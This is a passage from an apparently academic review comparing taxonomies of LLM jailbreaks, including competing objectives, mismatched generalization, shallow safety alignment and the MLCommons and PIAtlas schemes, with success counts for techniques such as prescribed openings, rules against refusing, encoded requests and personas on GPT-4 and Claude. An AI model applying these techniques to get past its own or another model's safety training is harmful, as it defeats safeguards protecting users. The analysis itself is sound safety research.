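The encoding attack succeeded once on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11 times on GPT-4. This supports mismatched generalization, which requires a model to be able to handle the input but lack safety training for it. If the model can't handle the input, the attack should fail because the model is confused, not because it refuses. Attacks that rely on competing objectives shouldn't depend on ability in the same way, since almost any chat model can follow an instruction about how to begin a response. The opening-phrase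 attack succeeded 9 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 times on GPT-4, and the rules against refusing succeeded 9 and 8 times.

However, the comparison supports only the part about ability, not the part about missing safety training, because any theory would predict that a model can't answer a request it can't read. GPT-4 also refused about two-thirds of the encoded requests, so its safety training did extend to them to some degree. The two models differed in safety training as well as ability, since OpenAI had given GPT-4 more of it. The harmless question isn't a reliable check either, because Claude v1.3 failed it under the same attack but still answered 12 of the harmful requests.

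Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't remove competing objectives, because that problem comes from what developers train for, and that they may make mismatched generalization worse, because safety training has to cover each new ability. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that attacks using ciphers and rare languages tended to produce poorer answers than their refusal rates suggested, and similarly predicts that these attacks will become more of a threat as models improve.

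### Are these really two causes?

Wei and colleagues concede that they had only indirect confirmation. They could see what GPT-4 and Claude wrote but not the training data or the weights, and they called for replications on open models. The limitation matters because both hypotheses are about training, and the experiment varied only the prompts.

Safety training may also fail for only one reason. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a "failure of invariance", in which a change in the prompt's surface form moves the model away from refusing even though the harmful intent stays the same. One could treat competing objectives as a special case of poor coverage. If safety training had included enough prompts that demand an opening phrase, perhaps the model would have learned to refuse those as well. *Generalization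 Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives some support to this view, arguing that safety training only makes existing refusals more likely and so probably won't extend to attacks outside the training data. However, it bases this partly on studies of how reinforcement learning affects reasoning, so applying it to refusals is an extrapolation.

More varied safety data would probably help against both kinds of attack, as the single-cause view holds. But calling something a failure of invariance mostly restates the problem, that the model responded differently to the same request. It doesn't explain why the encoding attack needed a more capable model and the opening phrase didn't. Outweighing a model's preference for refusal also differs from the model never having formed one, even if both lead to the same answer.

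A more serious problem is that almost any successful jailbreak can be described as a conflict of goals. The model has by definition followed an instruction that its safety training called for it to refuse, so one can always say that instruction following overrode safety. Competing objectives would then include every jailbreak, and the label would not explain why any of them worked. Surveys have already applied the label more broadly than Wei and colleagues did. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) adopts both failure modes but puts distracting extra tasks and requests for encyclopedia articles under competing objectives, whereas Wei and colleagues had used distracting tasks and requests for website content as examples of mismatched generalization.

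The class can still be useful if each label must come with a testable claim. Whoever applies the label should say which part of the prompt creates the conflict and predict that removing it will weaken the attack. This prediction holds for the rules against refusing on GPT-4 and for the opening phrase on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Many published labels come without such a claim. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), for example, divides attacks into the same two types as background for a detector.

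### Shallow safety training

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) proposes a further cause of failure and tests it on open models. It argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, so little remains to stop the model from complying once it gets past those tokens without refusing.

Their first piece of evidence is how uniform refusals are. Given 330 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma 7B began with a single phrase 96.7% of the time. The researchers then took the base versions of these models, which had no safety training, and started their responses with the first words of a refusal. The rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the Llama base model, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4%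 to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. A model that has begun to refuse will usually carry on refusing, because that is how such text tends to continue.

They also measured how much each safety-trained model's next-token predictions differed from its base model's at each position in harmful answers. The differences were large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

A simple calculation shows how training could end up like this. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

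$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model begins one, multiplied by the probability that it continues once it has begun. Safety training can bring this product to zero by preventing harmful openings, while leaving the model certain to continue any that occur. Ordinary training data does little to correct this. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

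Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that most of what safety training teaches goes into the opening of a refusal. A model learns little from tokens it already predicts with confidence, and once a refusal has started, the base model can predict much of the rest. They prove a version of this for a model that is almost certain of every later token. Their measurements on two Llama models fit the general idea but don't meet the conditions of the proof, because the average probability rose only to around 0.5, and at that level their bound rules out nothing. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces the problem to stronger training signals at early tokens, and argues that it affects all the common training methods.

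To test whether depth matters, Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training on 256 harmful requests. In many of the training examples, the response began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model produced harmful output 42.1% of the time and the retrained model 2.8%. The success rate of attacks that append an optimised string to the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The model's usefulness on ordinary tasks dropped only slightly. This is stronger evidence than the 2023 ablations because the experiment changed the training and not just the prompt. But the comparison alone can't separate the effect of deeper safety training from the effect of more safety training.

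The results also apply only partly to jailbreak prompts, because two of the three kinds of attack that Qi and colleagues ran on the retrained model can't be carried out by writing a prompt. Those two supply the start of the model's response or change its sampling settings. The third puts optimised strings in the prompt, and about 18% to 19% of those attempts still succeeded.

Shallow safety training is probably better understood as a weakness behind both of the original failure modes than as a third class of prompt. It fits competing objectives closely. Wei and colleagues had already suggested that once a response has started, pretraining favours continuing it over an abrupt reversal, and Qi and colleagues showed that safety training does little to change this. Shallowness also explains why a model doesn't stop partway through answering an encoded request, but not why it didn't refuse in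 its first few words. Mismatched generalization offers an explanation for that.

The boundaries between categories are unsettled, and researchers classify optimised strings differently. Wang and colleagues classify them under mismatched generalization, as a way of obscuring the request. Qi and colleagues attribute their success to shallow safety training, because the usual method searches for a string that makes the model more likely to begin its response by agreeing. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy* adds two groups to the original pair, adversarial robustness and mixed attacks.

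Other work has qualified the idea that safety training is shallow. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text inserted well into a refusal can redirect a model, so they argue that depth is only part of the problem and that models need to learn to recover at any point. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmfulness can still be detected in a model's internal state deep into a response, and that reinserting the markers that normally open the assistant's turn makes it easier to detect. The model apparently keeps information about harm that doesn't show in its output.

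Safety training does not have to be shallow, either. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, citing the 2024 study. But its own model, which writes an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer, differs from the untrained version throughout the assessment, and most around the decision.

### Same data, different jailbreaks

If coverage determined which jailbreaks work, two models with the same pretraining data and the same safety data should fail on the same prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took small open models (one billion parameters) that other researchers had pretrained on 25 collections of text. Each collection had three models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.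 They safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which made 150 models, and sent each one 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times per prompt.

The agreement score for two models measures how closely their non-refusal rates match from prompt to prompt, with 1 as perfect agreement. Two safety-trained copies of the same pretrained model scored 0.984. Models from different pretraining runs on the same data scored 0.811, and models with different data scored 0.779. Repeating pretraining with a new seed therefore lowered agreement by 0.173, while changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data.

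This counts against a strict version of the coverage explanation. A model's training data doesn't fully determine which prompts will get past it, and chance in pretraining matters a good deal. The data still accounted for an estimated 49% of the variation in how often models failed overall, though the uncertainty runs from 12% to 70%.

The results don't rule out a looser version of the explanation. Even the models with different data agreed fairly well, at 0.779, perhaps because they shared gaps in coverage or just because some attacks are stronger than others. The 25 collections may also have covered kinds of input that were too similar to make much difference. A more direct test would add one kind of input, such as encoded requests, to the safety training of some models but not others, and repeat this across several pretraining runs.

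## Three meanings of the word mechanism

Wei and colleagues explain jailbreaks by flaws that training leaves in a model. Several later taxonomies also claim to sort jailbreak prompts by mechanism, but their classes are often of a different kind, because researchers use the word for at least three things:

- A training flaw is a weakness that training has left in a model, such as a kind of input that safety training never covered.
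- An operation is a change that the attacker makes to the request, such as rewording it or putting it into a code.
- An internal process is something that happens in the model's computations as it reads the prompt and writes a response, such as the weakening of a signal that normally leads to a refusal.

Suppose someone writes a harmful request in a cipher and the model answers it. The operation is encoding. The training flaw may be that safety training included no requests in cipher, and the internal process may be that the model detects the harm only after it has begun to answer. These are separate facts, because the request would still be in cipher even if safety training had included thousands like it and the model had detected the harm at once but answered anyway.

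One can tell which meaning a taxonomy uses by asking what evidence would show that a prompt is in the wrong class.

| Type of label | What would show that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Visible pattern | The prompt lacks the feature. |
| Operation | A comparison with the original request shows that the attacker made a different change. |
| Training flaw | Developers fix the supposed flaw by retraining, and the prompt works as often as before. |
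| Internal process | The process doesn't occur when the prompt works, or researchers block it and the prompt still works. |

Readers can check the first two rows without a model, but checking the other two requires one, and the result holds only for the model tested. Outsiders can't retrain commercial models, so they usually ablate the prompt instead. An ablation can show that part of a prompt matters, but more than one flaw could explain why.

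### A taxonomy of operations

MLCommons (2026) announced a "mechanism-first" taxonomy of jailbreak prompts in February, as version 0.7 of its jailbreak project. In version 0.5, it had described attacks more loosely, as based on templates, encodings or optimisation. Version 1.0 of the benchmark, from October, uses the new taxonomy unchanged.

According to the announcement, the taxonomy classifies attacks by how they manipulate the model's behaviour. The governing principle that Maple and colleagues give in the methodology paper is subtly different. It concerns how an attacker manipulates a single prompt to make the model break its rules, so the object of the manipulation is now the prompt. They also set six requirements for a taxonomy that a benchmark can use:

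1. It covers only single prompts sent to a finished model, which excludes poisoned training data, attacks spread over a conversation and flaws in the surrounding software.
2. Its top level divides attacks by mechanism, and not by harm or by the part of the system they target.
3. Every prompt belongs to exactly one of the lowest-level classes, or leaves.
4. Each split uses a single criterion.
5. Every class contains prompts that testers can actually run.
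6. The classes together cover the major families of attack.

The resulting taxonomy has four families, each with two categories.

| Family | What the attacker changes | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | The wording or spelling of the request, but not its meaning | Plain perturbations; transfer perturbations |
| Encoding abuse | The form of the request, using codes, special characters or structured formats | Unicode and encoding tricks; wrappers and schemas |
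| Overt carriers | The open instructions around the request, such as a persona or an order to disregard rules | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | The arrangement of the parts of the prompt | Context framing; fragment assembly |

The eight categories divide into seventeen leaves. Plain perturbations, for example, include editing single characters and rewording short passages. Maple and colleagues write that at every split, "membership depends solely on the observable properties of the prompt".

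They do offer explanations of why the attacks work, writing that perturbations exploit weaknesses in how software splits text into tokens and in filters that look for particular words. But they don't use these explanations when labelling. If a misspelt request turned out to work for some other reason, it would stay in the leaf for character-level edits.

The rules for deciding when the taxonomy was finished don't involve models' responses either. The team drafted the four families from existing knowledge, then tried to place attacks in them from papers and practitioners' lists, in a search covering 2015 to 2025. They revised the classes until every attack fitted exactly one leaf and no class needed splitting or merging.

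If "mechanism" means a training flaw, this scheme classifies prompts by visible pattern, though much more carefully than Liu and colleagues' scheme does. Each split has a written rule, and each leaf has an example and a list of cues for what to include and exclude.

Labelling an operation may require seeing the original request as well as the prompt, because a reworded request can look like any other. Benchmark testers have the original because they start from it, but a moderator who finds the prompt in a chat log has only the finished text.

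Two of the taxonomy's rules also depend on more than the text. Plain perturbations are edits made by hand for one request. Transfer perturbations come from automated rewriting or large-scale trials, and their makers intend to reuse them. A person and a program could produce the same sentence, and its category would depend on how and why it was made.

The other rule concerns prompts that combine several operations. Maple and colleagues assign each prompt to the primary mechanism by which the unsafe request gets past the model's safeguards. Which operation contributed most to the bypass depends on the model, and determining it properly would take an ablation.

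The taxonomy's coverage also has a gap, because the scope statement excludes attacks that work across languages even though the sixth requirement lists translation among the strategies to cover. Translation into a rare language is a standard example of mismatched generalization.

### Why a benchmark sorts by operation

Maple and colleagues had good reasons to prefer observable classes. For example, these classes make it easier for different organisations to label prompts the same way.

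A benchmark also needs a balanced sample of attacks. Informal collections contain many well-known role-play templates and few examples of less famous techniques. Suppose that a model gives violating responses to 10% of role-play prompts and 60% of encoded ones. Its measured failure rate would be 15% on a collection of 90 role-play prompts and 10 encoded ones, but 35% on an evenly divided collection. If testers switched from the second collection to the first, the model would appear much improved even though it hadn't changed.

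Finally, classes have to keep their meaning from one release to the next. The taxonomy lets the team add new leaves without moving older prompts. Labels for training flaws might have to change when a developer changes its safety training. For example, if the developer added enciphered requests to that training, a prompt that exploited mismatched generalization in the old model might not do so in the new one.

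The word "mechanism" also makes more sense when compared with the frameworks the team wanted to improve on. Many of these, including ones from the US standards agency NIST and the software-security organisation OWASP, group attacks by harm or outcome, so an encoded request and a reworded one might share a label such as "policy evasion". A reader learns more about how an attack works from the name of the operation than from such a label.

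The team also contrast their classes with "surface features". This contrast is harder to defend because an operation is still something the attacker did to the text, even though many templates can share it.

### Familiar patterns with explanations attached

*Guarding the Guardrails* also describes its taxonomy as "mechanism-oriented". The researchers combined classes from earlier papers and refined them after a challenge in which 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, an Italian and English chat model. They labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand. Not all of these conversations are attempted jailbreaks in Wei and colleagues' sense, because some tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden word, tested whether it would follow a developer's instructions, not whether it would keep to its safety training.

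The seven families are impersonation and fictional scenarios, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning. Three of these are close to the three types of Liu and colleagues. The paper matches impersonation with pretending, privilege escalation with the class of the same name, and cognitive overload with attention shifting, although it credits attention shifting to Yu and colleagues.

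Calling the last of these "cognitive overload" goes beyond describing the prompt, because it implies that a complicated context draws the model's attention away from its safety constraints. The challenge could show that people write such prompts and that some of the prompts work, but researchers would have to look inside the model to show that diverted attention was the reason.

Privilege escalation raises a similar problem. The family includes prompts that claim administrator access and prompts that tell the model it has already been jailbroken, but also requests written in capital letters. *Guarding the Guardrails* explains that capitals increase compliance by imitating the style of an urgent command.

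That may be right, but capitals also change how the text splits into tokens. If that is why the prompt works, it belongs under obfuscation. Reading the prompt can't show which explanation is correct, but a tester could compare full capitals with an equally odd style that conveys no authority, such as random capitals. If both worked equally well, the authority explanation would look doubtful.

The paper also uses "mechanism" in different senses for different families. It explains encoding by mismatched generalization, a training flaw, and overload by internal limits on computation and attention. It defines privilege escalation largely by the claims in the prompt.

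Families defined in such different ways can overlap, since an enciphered puzzle could both exploit a gap in training and overload the model. This helps explain why the paper classifies Wei and colleagues' distraction attacks as cognitive overload, although Wei and colleagues had used them as examples of mismatched generalization. Both groups could agree on what such a prompt contains and still disagree about why it works.

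### What additions to the original pair concede

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* stays closer to Wei and colleagues and defines its classes by regions of the training data. The largest region is all the text used in pretraining. Two smaller regions, one of helpful responses and one of harmful responses, come from the preference data, the examples that teach a model which responses people prefer. Competing objectives corresponds to the overlap of these two regions, the responses that are both helpful and harmful. Mismatched generalization corresponds to the pretraining text that the preference data doesn't cover.

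The paper adds a third flaw to these two, lack of robustness. In this case, the preference data includes harmful examples of the relevant kind, but too few to make refusal reliable, so a small change to the prompt can get the model to answer. This class includes typos, paraphrases and optimised strings. Researchers had struggled to fit optimised strings into either of the original two classes.

This addition implies that coverage is a matter of degree, whereas in the original hypothesis safety training either covers a kind of input or doesn't. A region with a few examples differs from an empty one only in the number of examples, and the definition includes no threshold between them.

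*A Domain-Based Taxonomy* gives a second explanation for the same class, in which the model has learned over-specific rules from noise in its data. More examples should fix the first problem but might not fix the second, so an experiment could distinguish them. Within the class, the paper groups text attacks by the access they need, the kind of change they make and whether the result is readable. These criteria all describe the attack rather than the model's training.

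The fourth class, mixed attacks, concedes that the flaws don't exclude one another. The paper lists ten mixed text attacks or sets of attacks:

- Three combine competing objectives with lack of robustness.
- Three combine mismatched generalization with lack of robustness.
- Two combine the original pair.
- Two combine all three flaws.

Wei and colleagues' own work appears among those that combine the original two. Mixing only means that an attack needs more than one label, not that training has a further flaw. A scheme that allowed several labels would not need a class for mixed attacks.

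Wei and colleagues treat a request for an agreeable opening phrase as a case of competing objectives. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy* classifies a related case, in which attackers can write the opening of the response themselves, as "output" mismatched generalization, on the grounds that safety training may cover the request and still fail once a response has started to comply.

Qi and colleagues' retraining experiment supports this reading, since training a model on responses that recover from a harmful start made supplied openings far less effective. Labeling a jailbreak as a training flaw requires this kind of evidence, although the experiment didn't test prompts that request an opening phrase.

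Few of the paper's labels have such support. It classifies attacks from published descriptions, and for commercial models nobody outside the company can see which region of the preference data a prompt falls into. Maple and colleagues, in a table comparing earlier frameworks, say this taxonomy meets only one of their six requirements, which is a reasonable verdict for a benchmark.

### Separate taxonomies for why and how

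In *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* (2026), Zhou, Sun and Meng sort 43 attack methods under two separate taxonomies. The operational taxonomy covers how attackers carry out a method: whether they use one query or several, whether the text is natural or garbled, what access they have to models, and what help they get from other language models. The technical taxonomy covers the weaknesses that the methods exploit.

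The technical taxonomy has four types of weakness, two from training and two from the way models generate text:

- Out-of-distribution attacks exploit kinds of input that are rare in the training data, much as in mismatched generalization.
- Implicit-pattern attacks exploit human-like habits that the model has learned, such as responding to persuasion or playing a role.
- Attention-dilution attacks surround the harmful request with text that competes for the model's attention.
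- Prefix-dependency attacks rely on the model continuing the response it has begun without reconsidering it.

Only the first two are training flaws. The others concern internal processes, and the definition of attention dilution shows how hard these are to separate from operations. It uses two ratios:

$$\frac{\text{length of the whole prompt}}{\text{length of the original request}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\text{attention to distracting text}}{\text{attention to harmful text}}.$$

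When a 1,000-token prompt contains a 20-token request, the length ratio is 50, which anyone can calculate from the text. The attention ratio depends on how strongly the model weights each token as it processes the prompt, which outsiders can't observe in a commercial model.

Zhou and colleagues give attacks one sublabel if the length ratio dominates and another if the attention ratio does. But of the 28 methods in their table with either sublabel, 20 have both and eight have only the length sublabel. They acknowledge that attacks often combine the two techniques, which makes it hard to tell how well each works alone.

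The four main types also overlap. By a count from the same table, 31 of the 43 methods have at least two of them, and two have all four. The three researchers labelled every method independently and settled disagreements by discussion, which makes the labels less dependent on one person's judgement. But three people can agree on a wrong explanation. For instance, they class attacks that optimise a string of gibberish as exploiting human-like habits, apparently because these attacks search for a string that works. That search is part of how the attacker made the prompt and doesn't show that the model is following a human habit.

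Zhou and colleagues also look for correlations between the two taxonomies. Methods that search for implicit patterns tend to use repeated queries (a correlation of 0.57), and prefix-dependency methods that need full access to a model tend not to target closed models (−0.53). Both correlations are statistically significant, but they largely follow from the definitions, since a search usually takes several attempts and closed models don't provide full access. They therefore don't help show that the methods exploit the weaknesses named.

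The researchers acknowledge that when an attack involves several mechanisms, there is no principled way to work out how much each contributes to its success. Some of the quantities in their definitions, such as a model's ability to reconsider a response as it writes, also can't yet be measured directly.

### A difference of degree

These taxonomies label prompts by pattern, operation, training flaw or internal process. The four kinds of label require different amounts of evidence, and researchers can move a prompt from one kind to the next as they study it, so the taxonomies don't divide neatly into pattern schemes and mechanism schemes.

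Some jailbreak prompts ask the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Anyone can see this request in the prompt, and anyone with the original prompt can confirm that the attacker added it. Wei and colleagues' ablation on GPT-3.5 Turbo supports the claim that the request exploits a conflict between training goals, though it doesn't rule out other flaws. Determining what happens inside the model when the request works would require measuring the model's internal state.

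A well-supported label for a training flaw is in some respects more useful than a pattern label, because it can connect prompts that look nothing alike and it suggests what a developer should change. But it has to come from a test on a model. If someone labels a newly found prompt "mismatched generalization" after only reading it, the label is a guess based on the prompt's visible pattern.

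## Placing the same prompts in both schemes

If each of Liu and colleagues' pattern types matched only one of Wei and colleagues' two failure modes, anyone could tell from a prompt's appearance why it works. One way to check is to build a crosswalk, a table that lists each technique's label under both schemes.

### Eight techniques

| Technique | Pattern type | Failure mode | Reason for the failure mode |
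|---|---|---|---|
| A persona without limits | Pretending | Competing objectives | Staying in character is an instruction, and refusing would break it. |
| A claimed special mode | Privilege escalation | Competing objectives | The rules of the mode are instructions that leave no room for a refusal. |
| A story to continue | Attention shifting | Competing objectives | Pretraining favours carrying on a text over breaking it off. |
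| A translation task | Attention shifting | Either | The task conflicts with refusing, and safety training may not cover a rare language. |
| An encoded request | None | Mismatched generalization | The model can read the code, but safety training probably included few examples of it. |
| A prescribed opening | None | Competing objectives | A refusal is unlikely to follow the opening. |
| An unusual output format | None | Either | The format may rule out the usual refusals, or safety training may not cover it. |
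| An encoded request with a prescribed opening | None | Both | Each part brings its own failure mode. |

Most of these failure modes are educated guesses. Wei and colleagues ran ablations on only two of the eight techniques, the prescribed opening and the encoded request.

Mechanisms and pattern types have a many-to-many relation. The competing objectives mechanism covers techniques from all three pattern types and one that has no type, while the attention shifting type includes techniques that may work through different mechanisms. A label of pretending or privilege escalation suggests competing objectives, but readers can infer almost nothing about what a prompt looks like from the competing objectives label.

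Half of the techniques have no matching pattern type. One could stretch attention shifting to include them by arguing that decoding a message or filling in a format changes the task, but the type would then cover nearly everything except role-play and claims of authority. The lack of a type for prescribed openings is surprising, because they were common in the prompts that Liu and colleagues studied. Wei and colleagues tested four popular prompts from the same website, Jailbreak Chat, and Damianakis and Psounis find a prescribed opening in three of them.

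This also weakens the first two rows of the table. Each of the four popular prompts combines a persona or special mode with some control over how the response begins or unfolds. That control may be why the prompts succeed, so their success doesn't show that a persona creates a conflict of objectives by itself.

Prompts with identical labels can have very different results. Two of the four prompts, AIM and Evil Confidant, give the model an unrestricted character to play and dictate how its reply begins. With GPT-4, AIM succeeded on 24 of 32 requests and Evil Confidant on none. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against Evil Confidant but not AIM, but neither scheme has a label for this difference.

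### Breaking the patterns into components

Damianakis and Psounis have published a much finer crosswalk. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, has six classes:

- Instruction manipulation changes the command itself, for example by cancelling earlier instructions.
- Structural spoofing makes text look as if it came from a trusted source.
- Obfuscation changes the form of the request but keeps its meaning.
- Social engineering gives a reason to comply, such as a claim of authority.
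- Scenario framing changes the situation, for example with a persona, a special mode or a fictional world.
- Output coercion restricts the form of the response.

They placed each of Liu and colleagues' ten patterns in these classes. The four attention-shifting patterns fall into four of the six classes. Text continuation is output coercion, logical reasoning is social engineering, program execution is obfuscation, and translation is instruction manipulation, with obfuscation added if the request itself is in another language. The four patterns share only a task other than answering, which isn't enough to determine how a prompt is built or why it works.

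Character role play and sudo mode are both scenario framing, although Liu and colleagues put character role play under pretending and sudo mode under privilege escalation. Assumed responsibility, which appears in 62 of the 78 original prompts, is the hardest pattern to place. Liu and colleagues call it pretending, and Damianakis and Psounis call it social engineering. *Guarding the Guardrails* lists it among goal-conflicting attacks, a family it equates with competing objectives. Some of these placements are guesses, because the original paper gives no example of logical reasoning and defines "superior model" only vaguely.

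The same crosswalk covers the methods that Wei and colleagues tested, most of which are output coercion or obfuscation. Matching output coercion with competing objectives works for prescribed openings and rules against refusing, and matching obfuscation with mismatched generalization works for ciphers. These matches fail for unusual output formats, which are output coercion in PIAtlas but an example of mismatched generalization for Wei and colleagues. They also leave out personas, which are neither output coercion nor obfuscation.

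Damianakis and Psounis place both failure modes outside their taxonomy because the modes explain "why attacks work, not how built". This is the right place for them, though PIAtlas also makes causal claims. It describes the weakness each class exploits, and two of these descriptions closely resemble the failure modes. Obfuscation is supposed to work because training against attacks includes few encoded or reworded examples, and output coercion because a response that has got past the point of refusal tends to continue. However, annotators assign the labels from the text alone, so a label would still apply even if the explanation attached to it proved wrong.

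### Attention shifting as an explanation

A pattern label can turn into a causal claim when another researcher restates it. Summarising Liu and colleagues' three types of jailbreak prompt in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023) write that attention shifting exploits the language-modelling objective, which favours giving out the protected information while safety training opposes it. In their account, the prompt increases the weight of the language-modelling objective until it outweighs safety training. This would make attention shifting a case of competing objectives.

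The explanation fits prompts that give the model a story to continue, because pretraining trains a model to continue text. It fits the other patterns less well. A request written as a program or as a translation from a rare language may succeed because safety training included few requests in that form, which would be mismatched generalization. Shayegani and colleagues don't offer a test to distinguish the two explanations, and the study they were summarising varied whole templates rather than their parts.

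The survey also explains the three types in different ways. It describes pretending as engaging the model in a role-playing game, which is a pattern in the prompt. It explains privilege escalation as making the model believe that it no longer has to comply with its restrictions, which is a claim about the model's internal state. The remaining type is a claim about training objectives. A reader of the survey could mistake the three types for rival mechanisms.

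An ablation could test the claim about attention shifting. Researchers would keep a story prompt's subject and setting but remove the unfinished text, asking the model to answer within the setting instead of continuing a passage. If the attack works because the model tends to continue unfinished text, the success rate should fall. If it doesn't fall, the setting was probably responsible, and the prompt has more in common with pretending.

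### Three hard cases

Wei and colleagues' own attacks include three that are hard to classify by failure mode, and each is hard for a different reason.

Unusual output formats appear under both modes. Wei and colleagues classify requests for answers in JSON, a data-exchange format, as mismatched generalization, because safety training may not have included them. But they put "style injection" under competing objectives. Their example is a ban on long words, which makes the model's usual formal refusals unlikely. Both prompts restrict the form of the answer, and the researchers also call the JSON attack a style injection.

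Either explanation could apply to either prompt. A JSON answer leaves little room for a stock refusal, and safety training probably contained few refusals in short words. The results don't show which explanation is right. Out of 32 requests, the JSON attack succeeded on 11 with GPT-4 and 3 with Claude v1.3, and the ban on long words succeeded on 7 with GPT-4 and 8 with Claude v1.3.

A better test would give the JSON format an obvious place for a refusal. If the attack works through a conflict, this should weaken it, because the model could now follow the format and refuse. The change should matter much less if the model never learned to refuse in JSON. None of the 30 methods includes this comparison. The scheme allows a prompt to exploit either mode or both, so the problem is with the labels, which the researchers assigned without evidence that could distinguish the two modes.

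The encoding attack is harder to classify because it works far better when the prompt also asks for an encoded answer. Wei and colleagues suggest that asking for an encoded answer may affect the response in the same way as a prescribed opening, so the attack needs at least a second label. PIAtlas gives it two components, obfuscation for the request and output coercion for the answer.

Two labels still don't describe the combined effect of two techniques. With GPT-4, the plain version succeeded on 1 of the 32 requests, encoding only the request succeeded on 3, and encoding only the answer succeeded on 2. If the two gains added up, encoding both would succeed on $1+2+1=4$ requests, but it succeeded on 11. With Claude, the same sum gives 1, but encoding both succeeded on 12.

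Most of the attack's success thus came from combining the two parts. Perhaps the models could usually recognise a harmful request in plain text, and could usually begin a refusal if the answer was in plain text, so the attack had to interfere with both. The scheme is flawed here because it treats the failure modes as separate causes and cannot record that one matters mainly when the other is present.

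The strongest attacks combine both modes. The simplest combination uses a prescribed opening, rules against refusing, and an encoded request and answer. It succeeded on 18 of 32 requests with GPT-4 and 21 with Claude. Adding a style restriction raised these counts to 22 and 27. Adding a request for website content and further formatting rules then raised GPT-4's count to 30 but lowered Claude's to 26.

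A combination may do well because its parts reinforce each other, or just because it has several chances to work. As a rough comparison, suppose an attacker tried the three basic parts separately, and success with one had no bearing on success with another. With GPT-4, where they succeeded on 7, 8 and 11 requests, the share of requests on which at least one would succeed is

$$1-\frac{25}{32}\times\frac{24}{32}\times\frac{21}{32}\approx 62\%.$$

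The simplest combination reached 56%, which shows no clear sign of reinforcement. With Claude, the same calculation gives 47%, and the combination reached 66%. The comparison is crude, because some requests are easier than others whatever the attack, and 32 requests is a small sample. But it suggests that the parts may reinforce each other on Claude and not on the other model.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is a more useful test of the double label. The prescribed opening and the rules against refusing each succeeded on 9 requests with this model, but the combinations failed because it couldn't handle such complex inputs. That failure would be expected of an attack that exploits both modes at once, since the encoded part requires a capable model. The case is difficult to classify only if each prompt must have a single label.

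Shayegani and colleagues overstate how strong the combinations were. No single combination reached a 100% success rate on any model. They report 100% on all three models for attacks combining the two modes, but that figure comes from counting a request as a success if any of 28 attacks worked on it.

### Rules for mixed prompts

Damianakis and Psounis give a prompt every label whose test it passes. Annotators apply the tests in a fixed order, first decoding any hidden text so that they can apply the other tests to it. They use short rules to settle borderline cases. For example, arguing that the model shouldn't refuse is social engineering, but forbidding it to refuse is output coercion. Asking the model to translate a text is instruction manipulation, but writing the request in another language is obfuscation.

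However, giving a prompt several labels doesn't show how much each technique contributed to its success. *Guarding the Guardrails* also allows several labels, and reports that combined attacks that included prefix injection succeeded 31.1% of the time. The most effective pair combined prefix injection with objective juxtaposition, which mixes legitimate and harmful goals, and succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). These figures give no reason to think that adding objective juxtaposition helped.

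Maple and colleagues instead assign each attack in the MLCommons benchmark to the class of its dominant mechanism, but the dominant mechanism can change from model to model. When each part of the simplest combination in the 2023 experiment was tried alone, encoding succeeded most often on Claude (12 requests, against 5 for the rules against refusing) and, narrowly, on GPT-4 (11 against 8). On GPT-3.5 Turbo it succeeded least often (1, against 9 for each of the other parts). By this measure, a benchmark that assigns the combination to one class for all three models will mislabel it for at least one. An annotator who judges dominance from the text will also tend to choose the most conspicuous part, which may not be the part that works.

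The MLCommons methodology leaves out a prompt if no mechanism clearly dominates. This keeps the classes distinct but omits some of the most effective attacks. In the 2023 experiment, the four best attacks on GPT-4 were all combinations, and the best succeeded on 30 of 32 requests. The best attack that PIAtlas reduces to a single component, a string of distracting tasks, succeeded on 14. A benchmark that excluded every combination would have made GPT-4 look much safer than it was.

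The best remedy is to record pattern and cause separately. The pattern field would list every feature visible in the text. The cause field would name a failure mode, the model tested and the evidence, and would stay blank until someone had run a test. For the encoding attack, this field could record that the comparison between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 supports the claim that the attack needs a capable model, but that the gap in safety training remains an assumption. It could also record that the two encoded parts work mainly in combination.

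Many cause fields would stay blank, so a benchmark couldn't use them to sort its prompts. That seems better than guessing the causes. Separate fields don't prevent guessing by themselves. Zhou and colleagues used two taxonomies, but their labels for weaknesses still came from reading about the attacks.

### Do annotators agree?

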